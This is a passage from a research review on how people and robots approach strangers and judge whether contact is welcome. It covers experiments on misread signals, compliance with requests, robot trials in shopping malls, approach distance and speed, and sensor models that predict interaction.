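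More importantly, nobody surveyed the strangers. The second experiment gives a hint of how they might have answered. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own interest in talking to a fellow commuter at 2.57 on average, and estimated other commuters' interest in talking to them at 2.28. They slightly underestimated others' interest, but neither average suggests that most commuters wanted to talk. Someone can be willing to answer a stranger, and even enjoy the conversation, without having wanted the stranger to start it.

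Some researchers doubt that conversations with strangers are pleasant. Quoidbach and colleagues (2019) asked people about their mood at intervals during the day and found that they were less happy around strangers than they had been at the previous check. Schroeder and colleagues object that this method could not distinguish talking to strangers from merely being near them, as in a doctor's waiting room.

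### Why people expect so little

Schroeder and colleagues think the mistake sustains itself because passengers see that nobody is talking and infer that nobody wants to. They stay silent too, which gives the next passenger the same impression. Phones and headphones make this worse. One participant saw a carriage full of people wearing earphones, felt awkward and gave up.

People also miss signals that others do send. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, Boothby, Cooney and colleagues (2018) explain that people hold back signs of interest for fear of rejection, and that their partners, busy planning what to say next, often overlook the signs they do give. A silent observer might therefore notice more than either speaker.

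Clearer signals help people start conversations. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in which students in a dining hall were more likely to talk to a stranger when they had wristbands to show whether they were interested in a conversation. Correcting people's expectations may also help. Silicon Canals reported on a Stanford study in which undergraduates judged their peers to be less caring than those peers said they were. The researchers showed some students what their peers had said and encouraged them to take small social risks. Four months later, these students had an average of 0.44 more close friends than a control group.

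### Asking for help

People make a similar mistake when they ask for favours. In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) had participants estimate how many strangers would agree to a request, such as filling in a questionnaire, and then make the request. In the first three of their six studies, participants underestimated the likelihood of agreement by as much as 50%.

People underestimated others' willingness to help only when they asked directly. In other tests, Flynn and Lake found that people who signaled their need for help with just a look, or who handed over a questionnaire with the request written on it, overestimated how many would respond. People can easily ignore a look or a sheet of paper, but they have to refuse a polite spoken question out loud.

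Flynn and Lake concluded that people asking for help overlook how uncomfortable it is to say no. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, propose that people asking for help also underestimate how much others want to be helpful. Both explanations predict more agreement than people expect, and both are probably true of some helpers. The difference matters for consent, because the number of people who agree can't show whether they welcomed the request or agreed partly to escape an awkward moment and would have been happier if nobody had asked.

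*Ask in Person* describes two studies in which people who emailed requests to strangers overestimated how many would comply, whereas earlier research had found that people underestimate compliance when they ask face to face. This fits Flynn and Lake's explanation, because a stranger can delete an email without seeing the sender's disappointment. A user who tells an agent to email 50 strangers will therefore probably expect too many of them to help.

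Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) suspected that people are too quick to assume that someone who has refused one request will refuse the next. That is a reason for a person who needs help to ask again. Applying the same reasoning to an AI agent that can ask indefinitely is dangerous, because a "yes" given after repeated requests is weaker evidence that someone wants contact.

### Seeing interest that is absent

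Antonia Abbey and some women friends once shared a table in a crowded campus bar with two men they did not know. The women chatted to the men during a break in the music. The men took this as a sexual invitation, and the women eventually had to excuse themselves.

In *Sex Differences in Attributions for Friendly Behavior* (1982), Abbey tested whether this was common. A man and a woman who had never met talked for five minutes while another man and woman watched through one-way glass. All four then rated the two speakers. Men, whether speaking or watching, rated the woman as more promiscuous and seductive than women did. They also rated the male speaker in a more sexual way, so Abbey concluded that men generally tend to see the world in more sexual terms.

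The difference between men's and women's ratings was small. Edmondson and Conger (1995), in *The Impact of Mode of Presentation on Gender Differences in Social Perception*, point out that it came mainly from the ratings for "promiscuous", which averaged 2.2 from men and 1.7 from women on a 7-point scale, both close to "not at all". They also list three failed replications and several successful ones.

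Edmondson and Conger's own replication used 32 conversations between white students. They showed each conversation to new raters as a video, a sound recording or a photograph. Men again gave higher ratings, averaging 15.2 to women's 13.6 when summed over five adjectives, including "flirtatious" and "sexy". That is a gap of about a third of a point per adjective. The highest ratings came from people who saw only a photograph, which gave them the least information. Edmondson and Conger suggest that these raters may have fallen back on stereotypes. If so, an agent that has only someone's profile picture and job title should be especially wary of guessing what they would welcome.

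In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) used questionnaires to look for the same bias. They gave 289 undergraduates four situations, such as a woman smiling repeatedly at a man during a party, and asked how likely it was that she wanted sex, from −3 (extremely unlikely) to 3 (extremely likely). Participants answered about the opposite sex, about their own sex and about themselves.

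| Who gave the rating | Women's interest in sex | Men's interest in sex |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite sex | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| Others of the same sex | −0.34 | 1.29 |
| The people themselves | −1.69 | 0.54 |

The men rated women's interest about half a point higher than women rated other women's, and 1.8 points higher than women rated their own. Haselton and Buss acknowledge that intentions can't be measured directly. They argue that women may understate their own interest to protect their reputations and overstate other women's, so the true level should lie between women's two ratings, and therefore below men's.

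The table also shows a result that gets less attention: women's ratings of other women were much closer to men's ratings of women than to what women said about themselves. Outsiders of both sexes saw more interest than the women reported. So even if several people agree on how to label a video for a developer, the person in the video may disagree with them.

Haselton and Buss argue that natural selection favoured men who overestimated women's interest, because ancestral men lost little by pursuing an uninterested woman but lost a chance to reproduce if they overlooked an interested one. Their theory also predicted that men would not make this error about their sisters, and men rated their sisters' interest at −1.03, compared with 0.02 for other women on the same questions. But women also rated their brothers' interest much lower than other men's, which the theory had not predicted. A simpler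 explanation is that people don't like to think of a brother or sister in this way.

McKay and Efferson object to such theories on the grounds that a bias in what people do need not come from a bias in what they believe. A man may think a woman is probably uninterested and approach her anyway because he has little to lose if she turns him down. His approach is then poor evidence of whether he thought she was interested. A machine that learned from such approaches would wrongly infer that he thought so, when he was only willing to risk rejection.

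People sometimes send unclear signals on purpose. *The Misperception of Sexual Interest* explains that a plain signal exposes them to rejection and gossip, while an unclear one lets them make later signals stronger or weaker depending on the response. These signals resemble the small adjustments of path and gaze that come before a greeting. They work well when both people are willing to back off, but badly when one of them treats every ambiguous sign as encouragement.

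Ratings do not show how men then behave, which Carol Brooks Gardner studied in *Passing By* (1995) by interviewing women and men in Indianapolis. She described harassment in public places that ranged from shouted remarks and ogling to touching and following. Misread smiles cannot explain much of it, since a man who shouts from a passing car has hardly looked for a sign of willingness. Better judgement will not help a man who is not trying to judge, or an agent that only works to meet a quota of messages to send. The woman's response is also weak evidence of willingness, because she may smile to get away safely from a man who might insult her if she ignored him.

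### Agreeing without feeling free to refuse

The clearest evidence that people agree to things they might rather refuse comes from research on police searches. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) studied 203 undergraduates in a laboratory. An experimenter asked 103 of them to unlock and hand over their phones so the experimenter could search them outside the room. The other 100 only imagined being asked.

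Of the students who imagined the request, 28% said they would hand over the phone, and 14% said a reasonable person would. Of the 103 students who actually received the request, 100 (97%) handed it over. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 did so without hesitating, fewer than ten asked why, and two expressed unease or objected, so an observer would have seen almost no sign that anything was wrong.

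Yet the students did not feel especially free to refuse. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who received the request rated their freedom at 3.3, while those who imagined it expected 4.1. The experimenter was another undergraduate in ordinary clothes who did not press anyone to agree. Trust alone does not explain why the students felt less free than others expected, though they may have trusted the university and some may not have minded.

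In a second study, Sommers and Bohns tried telling participants they could refuse. This did not significantly reduce compliance or make people feel freer to refuse. Criminal Legal News' *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches* puts compliance in that study at 90%. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons rather than because they don't know their rights. If they are right, a robot that begins with "you are free to ignore me" may not make people feel free to ignore it.

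The gap between predicted and actual compliance has held up well. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), 27% of people predicted that they would permit a phone search, and 92% actually did. The gap also appeared for bag searches, in a more representative sample, and when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions. Outside the laboratory, about 85% of white drivers and 88% of minority drivers agreed to a search in Illinois traffic stops from 2015 to 2018, according to figures cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The pressure to agree must be weaker in most everyday approaches, because a shopper has much less to fear from a stranger with a question than a driver has from a police officer.

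Weaker pressure still matters, because everyday approaches are also much smaller requests. Saying yes to "have you got a minute?" takes so little effort that people can do it just to avoid slight embarrassment. Coming back another day, or replying to a message that was easy to ignore, is better evidence that someone welcomes contact.

### People whose signals others misread

Observers are less accurate still with people who use gaze and expression differently. In *Being versus Appearing Socially Uninterested* (2019), Jaswal and Akhtar argue that researchers have wrongly taken behaviour such as low eye contact as proof that autistic people don't want company. Many autistic people say they do want it, and some say they look away because eye contact is uncomfortable or because they listen better without it.

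Sasson and colleagues (2017) found that such misreadings happen within seconds. Non-autistic people who rated brief recordings formed worse impressions of autistic people than of non-autistic people, and were less inclined to spend time with the autistic people. The difference disappeared when raters only read a transcript of what the person had said, so they were reacting to how autistic people looked and sounded.

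Crompton and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that autistic and non-autistic people pass information to each other less well than to people like themselves. This suggests that problems are more likely to come from first impressions than from the conversation that follows. A robot that approaches only people who look at its camera would never talk to many autistic people.

The meaning of eye contact also varies between cultures. Akechi, Senju and colleagues (2013) found that Japanese adults judged faces looking straight at them to be angrier and less approachable than Finnish adults did. A steady look that seems inviting in Helsinki may therefore put people off in Tokyo, where looking away can be polite but might seem cold to a Finn. Each group reads its own culture's signals correctly, but a system that applied one rule to everyone would misread at least one group. Nationality is also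 only a rough guide to how a particular person uses eye contact.

### Which errors would an AI agent share?

These experiments all involved people approaching, asking or judging other people, so applying the results to machines is partly guesswork. The findings on differences in gaze and expression probably apply most directly. A camera-based system trained on non-autistic people's judgements would learn to treat averted eyes as a refusal, and would do so more consistently than any one person.

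Agents are also likely to overestimate interest when someone benefits from the contact. A sales agent has no sexual motive, but a developer who rewards it for each conversation it starts gives it an incentive to treat weak signs of interest as strong ones.

Fear of rejection seems to be much of what keeps commuters from talking to each other. An AI agent need not have that fear, but it could still learn commuters' pessimism about whether others want to talk, either from human labels or from records of where people chose to speak. Those records omit the approaches people were too afraid to make, so they contain little evidence that a passenger wearing headphones might have welcomed a conversation.

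Compliance is the hardest to predict. People may find it easier to refuse a machine because they do not expect to hurt its feelings. If so, stopping for a robot is better evidence of interest than stopping for a human assistant, and experiments in which people make the requests will overestimate how many would agree to a robot's. But shoppers could still feel much of the same pressure if they think that refusing will offend the staff, or that the robot works for security. Recipients could also feel it when an agent sends an email in its user's name, since those who know the user, or believe the user wrote the email, would be turning down a person.

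## How do robots approach people, and when are they welcome?

Robots have been approaching strangers in shopping centres since at least 2009, and engineers have become fairly good at getting people to notice a robot and understand what it is doing. They have learned less about whether people want it to come over. Most trials count how many people stop, and people may stop because they are interested, being polite, or seeing a robot for the first time.

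### Four ways an approach can fail

Satake, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How to Approach Humans?*, began with a humanoid robot that kept failing to start conversations in a Japanese shopping mall. Its job was to go up to passers-by and tell them about the shops. They sorted its failures into four kinds:

- Unreachable: the person had walked past before the robot could get there.
- Unaware: the person did not notice the robot, sometimes even when it spoke.
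- Unsure: the person saw the robot but could not tell whether it was trying to talk to them.
- Rejected: the person understood what the robot was doing and declined.

Only the people in the last group refused anything. Some of the unsure people were interested and would probably have talked to the robot if it had made its purpose clearer.

Satake and colleagues then built a robot to avoid these failures. It predicted where each pedestrian was heading, chose one, and planned a path that would bring it into that person's view. As it approached, it used its movements to show that it was about to start a conversation. These movements gave pedestrians something like the pre-opening people give each other, which the earlier robot had lacked.

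To choose a pedestrian, the robot calculated a score by multiplying four estimates, one for each kind of failure:

chance of reaching the person × chance that they notice × chance that they understand × chance that they accept

Multiplying the chances makes sense because each step depends on the one before it. For example, people can't reject a robot they haven't seen. Small risks also add up quickly. If each of the four chances were 80%, the approach would succeed only 41% of the time.

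This is a sensible way for a robot that advertises shops to find a likely listener, but it is a flawed test of consent because being easy to reach can make up for being reluctant. Suppose one shopper has a 90% chance of passing each of the first three steps and a 50% chance of accepting. Another has a 50% chance of being reached and a 90% chance of passing each of the other steps. Both score about 36%. If the approach fails, the robot has most likely bothered the first shopper but probably failed to reach the second. A designer who cared about this difference would have to look at the chance of acceptance separately.

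That chance is also the hardest of the four to estimate. A robot can measure distance and speed but not willingness, so Satake and colleagues used slow walking as a stand-in. Someone strolling through a mall probably has more time for a robot than someone striding towards the station. But people also walk slowly because they are tired, have a toddler with them or are reading a message, and none of these makes them want to hear about a shop. Later systems use more cues. Research on learned predictors of intent examines whether sensors can predict willingness, and one such predictor already steers a robot. *Preference-Based People-Aware Navigation for Telepresence Robots* describes a robot that combines its remote driver's commands with an estimate of how inclined the people nearby are to interact, and approaches or avoids them accordingly.

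### What the mall trial measured

In the mall, people stopped to listen in 33 of the new robot's 59 approaches (56%), compared with 20 of 57 (35%) for a simpler method.

The improvement came almost entirely from the early steps, as more people understood that the robot was approaching them. Among those who understood, rejection rates were similar, at 27% for the new robot and 29% for the simpler one. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 people understood the new robot's approach, compared with about 28 of the 57 for the simpler one.

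The new robot was rejected in about 12 of its 59 approaches (20%), compared with about 8 of 57 (14%) for the simpler method. Many of the people whom the simpler robot failed to reach, or who never noticed it, would have said no if it had got their attention. If a robot gets better at approaching people but not at choosing whom to approach, it will reach more unwilling people as well as more willing ones.

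The figures may slightly understate how useful slow walking is as a cue. People who understood the clumsy robot had probably already been watching it with some interest, so they may have been unusually willing. If so, matching their acceptance rate with a broader mix of pedestrians was a good result for the new robot. The trial can't confirm this because it did not compare robots that differed only in whether they prioritized slow walkers.

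### Showing availability

In *May I help you?*, Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015) studied how shopping mall staff decide when to speak to visitors and how they deal with those whose wishes they cannot read. The researchers wanted to avoid the poor strategies of talking to everyone in sight and waiting until someone spoke first.

The staff adjusted to what each visitor seemed to intend. When a visitor set off towards them, they took a few steps towards the visitor before either had spoken. When they were uncertain of a visitor's intent, they gave an availability display, behaviour that showed they were ready to help but did not start a conversation. The visitor could then come over, or carry on browsing without having to refuse help.

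Kato and colleagues programmed a robot to do the same and tested it in a real mall. They found that it was less intrusive to pedestrians and still started conversations. Displaying availability is therefore a useful alternative to speaking first or doing nothing. It also produces better evidence, since a visitor who walks over has shown more willingness than one who stops because a robot has spoken.

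The recordings behind this work are in *Dataset*, published by ATR, the Japanese research institute where the team worked. They contain the paths of people around a robot in the ATC shopping centre in Osaka. In one setting, the robot stayed in the middle of a hall and spoke only when a visitor started an interaction. In the other, which the researchers called "simply-proactive", it moved towards anyone who entered and began to speak once it was within two metres of a visitor who was in front of it.

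The researchers collected 63 paths of people who clearly intended to interact with the robot and 67 of people who had some other distinct intention. Some in the first group headed for the robot from the start, while others were walking elsewhere and changed course.

Some people in the second group also talked to the robot, but only after it came up to them. ATR reasonably counts them as people who did not intend to interact, because their paths show no sign of it. They are the hardest cases for anyone inferring consent, because the same path could come from someone who was glad the robot came over or someone who felt they had to answer it.

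Some of these conversations would not have happened if the robot had only displayed its availability, because a person who hasn't thought of asking for help may not respond to a quiet offer. This matters to someone who is lost and doesn't know that the robot gives directions, but it hardly matters to a shopper if the robot is advertising a shoe shop.

### Letting people make the first move

A much larger trial in the same shopping centre compared a robot that greeted people with one that gave them a reason to speak first. In *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall*, Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues (2021) put a robot about 30 centimetres tall on a desk in a corridor. It could not travel, but it turned to face the nearest pedestrian and did one of three things: raised its hand and said "Hello! Please talk with me!", held itself as if it had a headache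 and muttered that it was in trouble, or sang and danced.

If someone stayed in front of the robot for three seconds, it talked about a shop for 13 to 26 seconds. Anyone who listened to the end received a voucher for a bottle of water. The researchers counted 66,642 passers-by on video. They also hired four people experienced in handing out flyers to do the same job in the same place.

| Who tried to attract people | Passers-by who stopped | Stoppers who stayed to the end | Passers-by who stayed to the end |
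|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that greeted people | 5.7% | 33.9% | 1.6% |
| Robot that acted troubled | 10.6% | 42.0% | 3.6% |
| Robot that danced | 7.7% | 26.0% | 1.6% |
| Four human advertisers | 0.8% to 4.1% | 43.9% to 86.2% | 0.4% to 3.5% |

For the robot, the second column of figures leaves out children who stopped without an adult, because its sensors could not reliably detect them.

Okafuji and colleagues conclude that letting pedestrians start the conversation works better than greeting them. Their evidence against greeting is fairly strong. Greeting stopped the smallest share of people on both weekdays and weekends, and its rate was nearly the same on both, though the weekend gap between greeting and dancing was small (5.8% against 6.3%). The ranking of the other two behaviours is less stable. On weekdays the dancing robot stopped 10.9% of passers-by and the troubled one 9.3%, while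 at weekends the troubled robot was well ahead. The behaviours ran on different dates, so a change in the crowd could explain part of the difference.

A pedestrian who walks over and speaks first gives better evidence of willingness than one who answers a greeting, provided that they know what they are approaching. The people who came to the troubled robot saw a small machine that seemed to need help, but it gave them an advertisement they had not agreed to hear. This kind of deception can invalidate consent, and it exploits people's kindness. Okafuji and colleagues suggest that people left the dancing robot early because they had come for fun and were disappointed by the sales talk. People who came to help the troubled robot experienced the same mismatch but stayed longer, perhaps because it seems unkind to walk away from something in distress.

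The human advertisers got fewer people to stop than the robot did, but kept more of those who stopped. They could notice who looked interested and adapt what they said, whereas the robot gave its talk regardless of what people said. The comparison is not exact, because the advertisers had leaflets, earned a bonus for the vouchers they gave out, and were not allowed to get in anyone's way.

Most passers-by ignored all of them. More than nine in ten walked past the greeting robot, which suggests that people in a busy corridor feel little obligation to answer a small robot on a desk. But they ignored the human advertisers at least as often, so this does not show that machines are easier to refuse. Shoppers may have learned to ignore anyone promoting something.

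Counting the people who stopped also overstates how many were interested. People in groups made up between 60% and 66% of those who stopped and at least 86% of those who stayed to the end. Okafuji and colleagues think that when one member of a group took an interest, the others waited. Someone waiting for a friend has accepted a short delay but may not want to talk to the robot, like Pablo, who stood behind Pascale while she gave directions.

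### Refusing a trash can

A robot that offers a real service has a better reason to approach people than one that advertises. Yang, Mok and colleagues (2015) tested a simple example, a trash barrel on wheels, in *Experiences developing socially acceptable interactions for a robotic trash barrel*. The barrel appeared to drive itself, but a hidden person was steering it, a setup called a Wizard of Oz experiment. In eight lunchtime sessions at two crowded campus dining places, the team drove the barrel up to people and collected their rubbish.

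The barrel robot's purpose was obvious and using it took a second or two, but Fischer, Yang and colleagues (2015) found in *Initiating Interactions and Negotiating Approach* that people who did not want its service struggled to turn it down.

One likely reason is that people are used to refusing someone who can show that they have understood. When a diner shakes her head at a waiter, he nods and leaves. If she shakes her head at a robotic barrel, she doesn't know whether it has a camera, where the camera points or how the robot interprets the gesture. If it stays, she has to either try something more emphatic or pretend it isn't there. People usually discourage strangers by looking away, which works only if the stranger understands and responds.

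The operators had to recognize that hint and act on it for the barrel. The team found that collecting rubbish involved getting someone's attention, signalling an offer, acknowledging whether the person was willing, and then ending the encounter. If the barrel drives away without acknowledging a refusal, it has respected the person's wishes, but the person can't tell whether it will soon be back. Designers can easily forget the acknowledgement because the robot leaves either way.

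In interviews, people said they thought the barrel was motivated to collect trash. They took its social mistakes as a sign of greater autonomy, although a person controlling it had made them. This could make it even harder to refuse, since people who think the barrel wants their trash may feel slightly mean for keeping it.

Wendy Ju, who took part in the campus trials, later brought robotic trash barrels to New York City. Many people there were friendly to them, but some raised a middle finger and one knocked a barrel over. These refusals were clear, but they are a poor basis for a design because a robot that reacts only to hostility will keep bothering everyone who is too polite to show any. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a field study of trash barrel robots, points out that researchers know a lot about how people make sense of a robot one to one in a laboratory and much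 less about how they do so in public. Unlike laboratory volunteers, people eating lunch in a public place have not agreed to meet a robot.

### From which side, how fast and how close

Even people who want a robot to come to them care how it approaches. In *How May I Serve You?* (Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues, 2006), a robot brought seated participants an object they had requested. Most disliked it when the robot came straight at them from the front. They preferred it to come from the side, slightly favoring the right over the left.

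The best direction depends partly on whether the person has already agreed to the approach, and on how easily they can get away. The seated participants already knew that the robot was coming and why, so they didn't need a warning, and someone in a chair can't easily step aside for a robot coming straight at them. A pedestrian who doesn't expect a robot needs to see it early, and can walk around it, so the seated participants' results don't necessarily conflict with the design of Satake's robot, which tried to come into people's view so that they would notice it.

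In the same research, the robot approached at 0.4 metres per second and slowed to 0.25 as it came near. *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) reports that 60% of participants thought the final speed was about right and the rest thought it too slow. People walk at about 1.3 metres per second, so a robot this slow will reach fewer people but will seldom catch a pedestrian who wants to avoid it.

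Hall's zones don't fit robots exactly. Joosse and colleagues cite an experiment by Walters and colleagues in which people walked up to a robot. About 60% stopped in Hall's personal or social zone, but the other 40% went closer than people normally stand to a stranger. In another experiment, people familiar with robots kept less distance than people who weren't. But people who choose to stand close to a robot may not want it to come that close on its own initiative.

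Joosse and colleagues tested how people react when a robot or a person comes too close. They asked 85 people to search for figures on a "Where's Waldo?" poster, but had removed two of the five figures so that nobody could finish. After a minute, either a robot about 140 centimetres tall or a person of the participant's own sex came up from the right and stopped far too close. Participants did not know this would happen. The person kept a neutral face and avoided eye contact. Two coders watched the videos and rated each participant's reactions, such as looking anxious, smiling, leaning or stepping away.

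Participants reacted less strongly to the robot than to the person, averaging 9.7 and 11.3 respectively on a combined scale from 3 to 15. They had weaker emotional responses to the robot, both negative and positive, but moved away from the two about equally. Approach speed (0.4 or 1.0 metres per second) made no significant difference.

Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a robot for the same reason that they forgive a small child or a tourist, who can't be expected to know the rules. They also give a more mundane explanation, that participants could hear the robot's motors as it approached in an otherwise empty room, while the person wore soft shoes. The robot was also shorter. A silent stranger who stands at someone's shoulder and stares past them is quite alarming too, so the study compared a fairly ordinary robot with a person who was behaving strangely.

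Even if people really do forgive a robot for coming too close, that gives designers little justification for letting it. People stepped away from the robot about as much as from the person, and stepping away is the clearest sign that the robot was too close. This tolerance may also fade as robots become common and people expect better of them. The sample was smaller than the 136 people the researchers calculated they needed.

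Their second experiment tested the effect of noise directly. A robot drove up to each of 80 people, who knew it was coming. For some, a loudspeaker played an engine sound that grew louder as the robot sped up and quieter as it slowed down, while for others the sound stayed the same. Participants rated the changing sound more helpful for anticipating what the robot would do (3.35 out of 5, against 2.73 for the constant sound), and they liked the robot more when it made the changing sound. They also felt safer with a robot 78 centimetres tall than with one of 163 centimetres. Accelerating and braking gently instead of abruptly did not improve their ratings. These effects were small, and this sample was also well short of the 184 people needed to detect them reliably.

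When a robot's sound fades as it slows, people can tell that it is about to stop and decide whether to move. A robot can use sound this way better than a person can, because it would seem odd for a person to hum louder while approaching someone.

### A robot that keeps offering help

Even after someone has accepted a robot's presence, the robot still has to judge when to speak and how close to stay. Two papers address this, but they appear to describe a single experiment, with the same 32 volunteers and the same average scores, so they should count as one piece of evidence. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a robot to offer help. *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (Bo, Hriscu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the volunteers' answers varied with personality and gender.

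Each volunteer played a nurse in a mock hospital storeroom in Barcelona, choosing food, fluids and pills for a patient. None of them worked in a hospital, and some choices depended on medical details such as blood pressure. A two-armed robot on wheels was their only source of help. Each volunteer did the task twice, once with each of two robot behaviors, in random order.

In one version, the robot followed the volunteer. Whenever the volunteer moved to another place or turned, the robot treated this as a possible need for help and offered some, unless they were already talking. If the volunteer spoke without facing the robot, it could reply that it would appreciate being looked at. In the selective version, the robot kept its distance and answered questions whichever way the volunteer was facing. It offered unrequested help only when the volunteer silently turned to face it or reached a part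 of the task where people were likely to get stuck. Even then, it asked before coming closer, saying, for example, "I can come if you want".

| Average result | Following robot | Selective robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 1.91 |
| Engagement | 3.64 | 3.57 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| Time taken | 303 seconds | 342 seconds |
| Moves between tables | 7.6 | 11.3 |
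| Remarks by the volunteer | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| Remarks by the robot | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Volunteers who preferred it | 14 | 15 |

Volunteers rated the robot that followed them as more intrusive than the other version, by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The extra attention did not make them more engaged. Yet they split almost evenly over which version they preferred, with three undecided.

Those who preferred the following robot said it was better company in an unfamiliar place, though they did not deny that it was intrusive. Some volunteers felt less supported and more isolated with the selective robot, which left more of the work to them. Others felt that constant offers of help undermined their sense of competence. A designer who only minimised intrusiveness would therefore have given nearly half of these volunteers the version they liked less.

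That result depends heavily on the setting. The volunteers had agreed to work with a robot, had an unfamiliar task and could not finish it without asking the robot for the patient's code. A similar robot following a shopper who knows where the bread is would have far less help to offer in return for the intrusion. The experiment tested how much help a robot should press on someone who has already accepted it, and provides little evidence about whether a robot should approach a stranger.

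It also can't show what made the following robot intrusive. The two robots talked nearly the same amount, so the number of remarks is unlikely to be the main reason. They differed in when they spoke, how close they stayed and whether they insisted on being looked at, and the experiment changed all of these together. Most volunteers commented that the robot's closeness was unnecessary and invasive, which suggests that distance mattered, and Hriscu and colleagues conclude that robots need "permission-aware movement". Demanding to be looked at would be particularly bad in a robot that works with autistic people, because some of them listen better when they look away.

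The selective robot's question is a simple way to ask for such permission. A robot cannot ask a stranger whether it may speak without speaking, but it can ask from across the room whether it may come closer. People can then talk with the robot without letting it approach. Many volunteers walked over to the robot to talk, though they could have stayed where they were or called it over. People are used to facing whomever they talk to, so when a robot keeps its distance, they may end up walking to it.

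Bo and colleagues tested which traits explained people's preferences between the robots and found that only gender had a significant effect, with men much less likely than women to prefer the selective one. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from 29 people, and the true difference could be anything from slight to enormous. Volunteers who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and stress, found the robots more intrusive in general. Bo and colleagues also repeat an older claim that people often react more strongly to a robot's distance from them than to another person's. They cite an early analysis of the poster experiment, but Joosse and colleagues have since found the opposite and called that analysis premature.

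Bo and colleagues want robots to adapt to each user's personality. A robot in a corridor doesn't know a stranger's personality and shouldn't guess it from their sex, so this can work only for people who deal with the same robot repeatedly. For everyone else, an easy way to refuse is more useful than a personality test. For example, the robot in Barcelona had a red button on its screen that cut off its speech and set it to listen again, though a volunteer had to stand close enough to press it.

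## Can sensors predict who wants to interact?

Sensors can predict fairly well who is about to use a robot, but usually only a second or so ahead, and less reliably when the robot moves to a new place. Predicting who wants to use it, or who would like it to come over, is much harder because a camera cannot record whether the prediction was right.

Researchers often call all of this "intention to interact", which blurs three different targets:

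- Will interact: the person goes on to touch the robot, use it or talk to it. A camera can check this afterwards.
- Wants to interact: the person has a wish that the robot could satisfy. A lost shopper may want directions and still walk past, not knowing that the robot gives them.
- Would welcome an approach: the person would be glad if the robot came to them. Someone who enjoys watching a robot from a bench may not want it any closer.

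Lorenzo-Louis, Amadio and colleagues (2026) make it unusually clear in *HUI360* that they predict interactions rather than intentions. They point out that nobody can observe an intention, so they call their task "interaction anticipation" and count only physical contact with the robot as an interaction.

### One passer-by, step by step

The 2009 mall robot judged willingness by walking speed. Current systems also use the person's path, body posture and head direction. *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model whose output splits into parts, which makes it easy to follow. One example in the paper is a person who walked up to and touched a stationary robot that was offering snacks, stickers and pins.

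1. Software finds the person in each frame of video, draws a box around them, traces their outline and marks 17 points on the body, such as the nose, shoulders and knees.
2. The model takes 32 frames, or about two seconds of video. The last frame comes about one second before the person touches the robot.
3. From the box and outline, the model works out where the person is, how large they look and how both are changing. A small neural network turns this into a score, which researchers call the geometry score.
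4. Another network examines how the body points are arranged and how they move, then adds a correction to the score.
5. A formula converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the robot reacts if that number passes a threshold.

The formula is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(geometry score + pose correction))

This person's pose correction was +0.98, which multiplies the odds of contact by about 2.7. If the geometry alone had given a 10% chance of contact, the correction would have raised it to 23%. But the person's total still fell short of the threshold, so one second before they reached out to the robot, a robot using this model would have classified them as someone walking past.

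An extended version adds a third score for head direction, estimated from points on the face. Head direction is only a rough guide to gaze, since someone facing the robot may be reading the sign behind it. The final score is also only a rough guide to probability. Yang and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.23 doesn't mean that 23 out of every 100 people with that score will touch the robot.

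### How good are the predictions?

Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues recorded their dataset, also called HUI360, in nine places over 20 days, using a robot with a 360-degree camera. The dataset contains 4,310 tracks, each following one person through the video, and 375 of them (9%) include contact with the robot. The researchers also labelled older recordings from two robotic trash barrels in public squares in New York. Only 419 of the 27,698 tracks in those recordings (1.5%) include contact.

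The researchers trained three standard kinds of model to predict contact one second ahead. The best was an LSTM, a neural network that processes frames in order and keeps information from earlier ones. They tested it on places or field sessions left out of its training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Base rate | AUC | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUI360 | HUI360 | 15.8% | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
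| New York | HUI360 | 15.8% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New York | New York | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| HUI360 | New York | 2.9% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The base rate is the share of people in the test who touched the robot. It is higher than in the full recordings because the researchers left out unsuitable tracks, such as very short ones.

AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who touched the robot than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

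Average precision is stricter. It ranks everyone in the test from highest score to lowest. For each person who touched the robot, it calculates the share of people ranked at or above that person who touched it, then averages these shares. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate, so 0.24 in New York is about eight times better than guessing.

F1 depends on the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real interactions that the model detects, and is high only if both are high.

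A robot that acts on its predictions would face a far harder task in New York than in HUI360, even though the AUC figures are only slightly worse. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of the people who will touch the robot and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In the HUI360 test, it would correctly flag 57 people and wrongly flag 75. In the New York test, it would correctly flag 123 and wrongly flag 1,016. A claim of "90% accuracy" for such a system is hard to judge without the base rate, which is the share of people who touch the robot.

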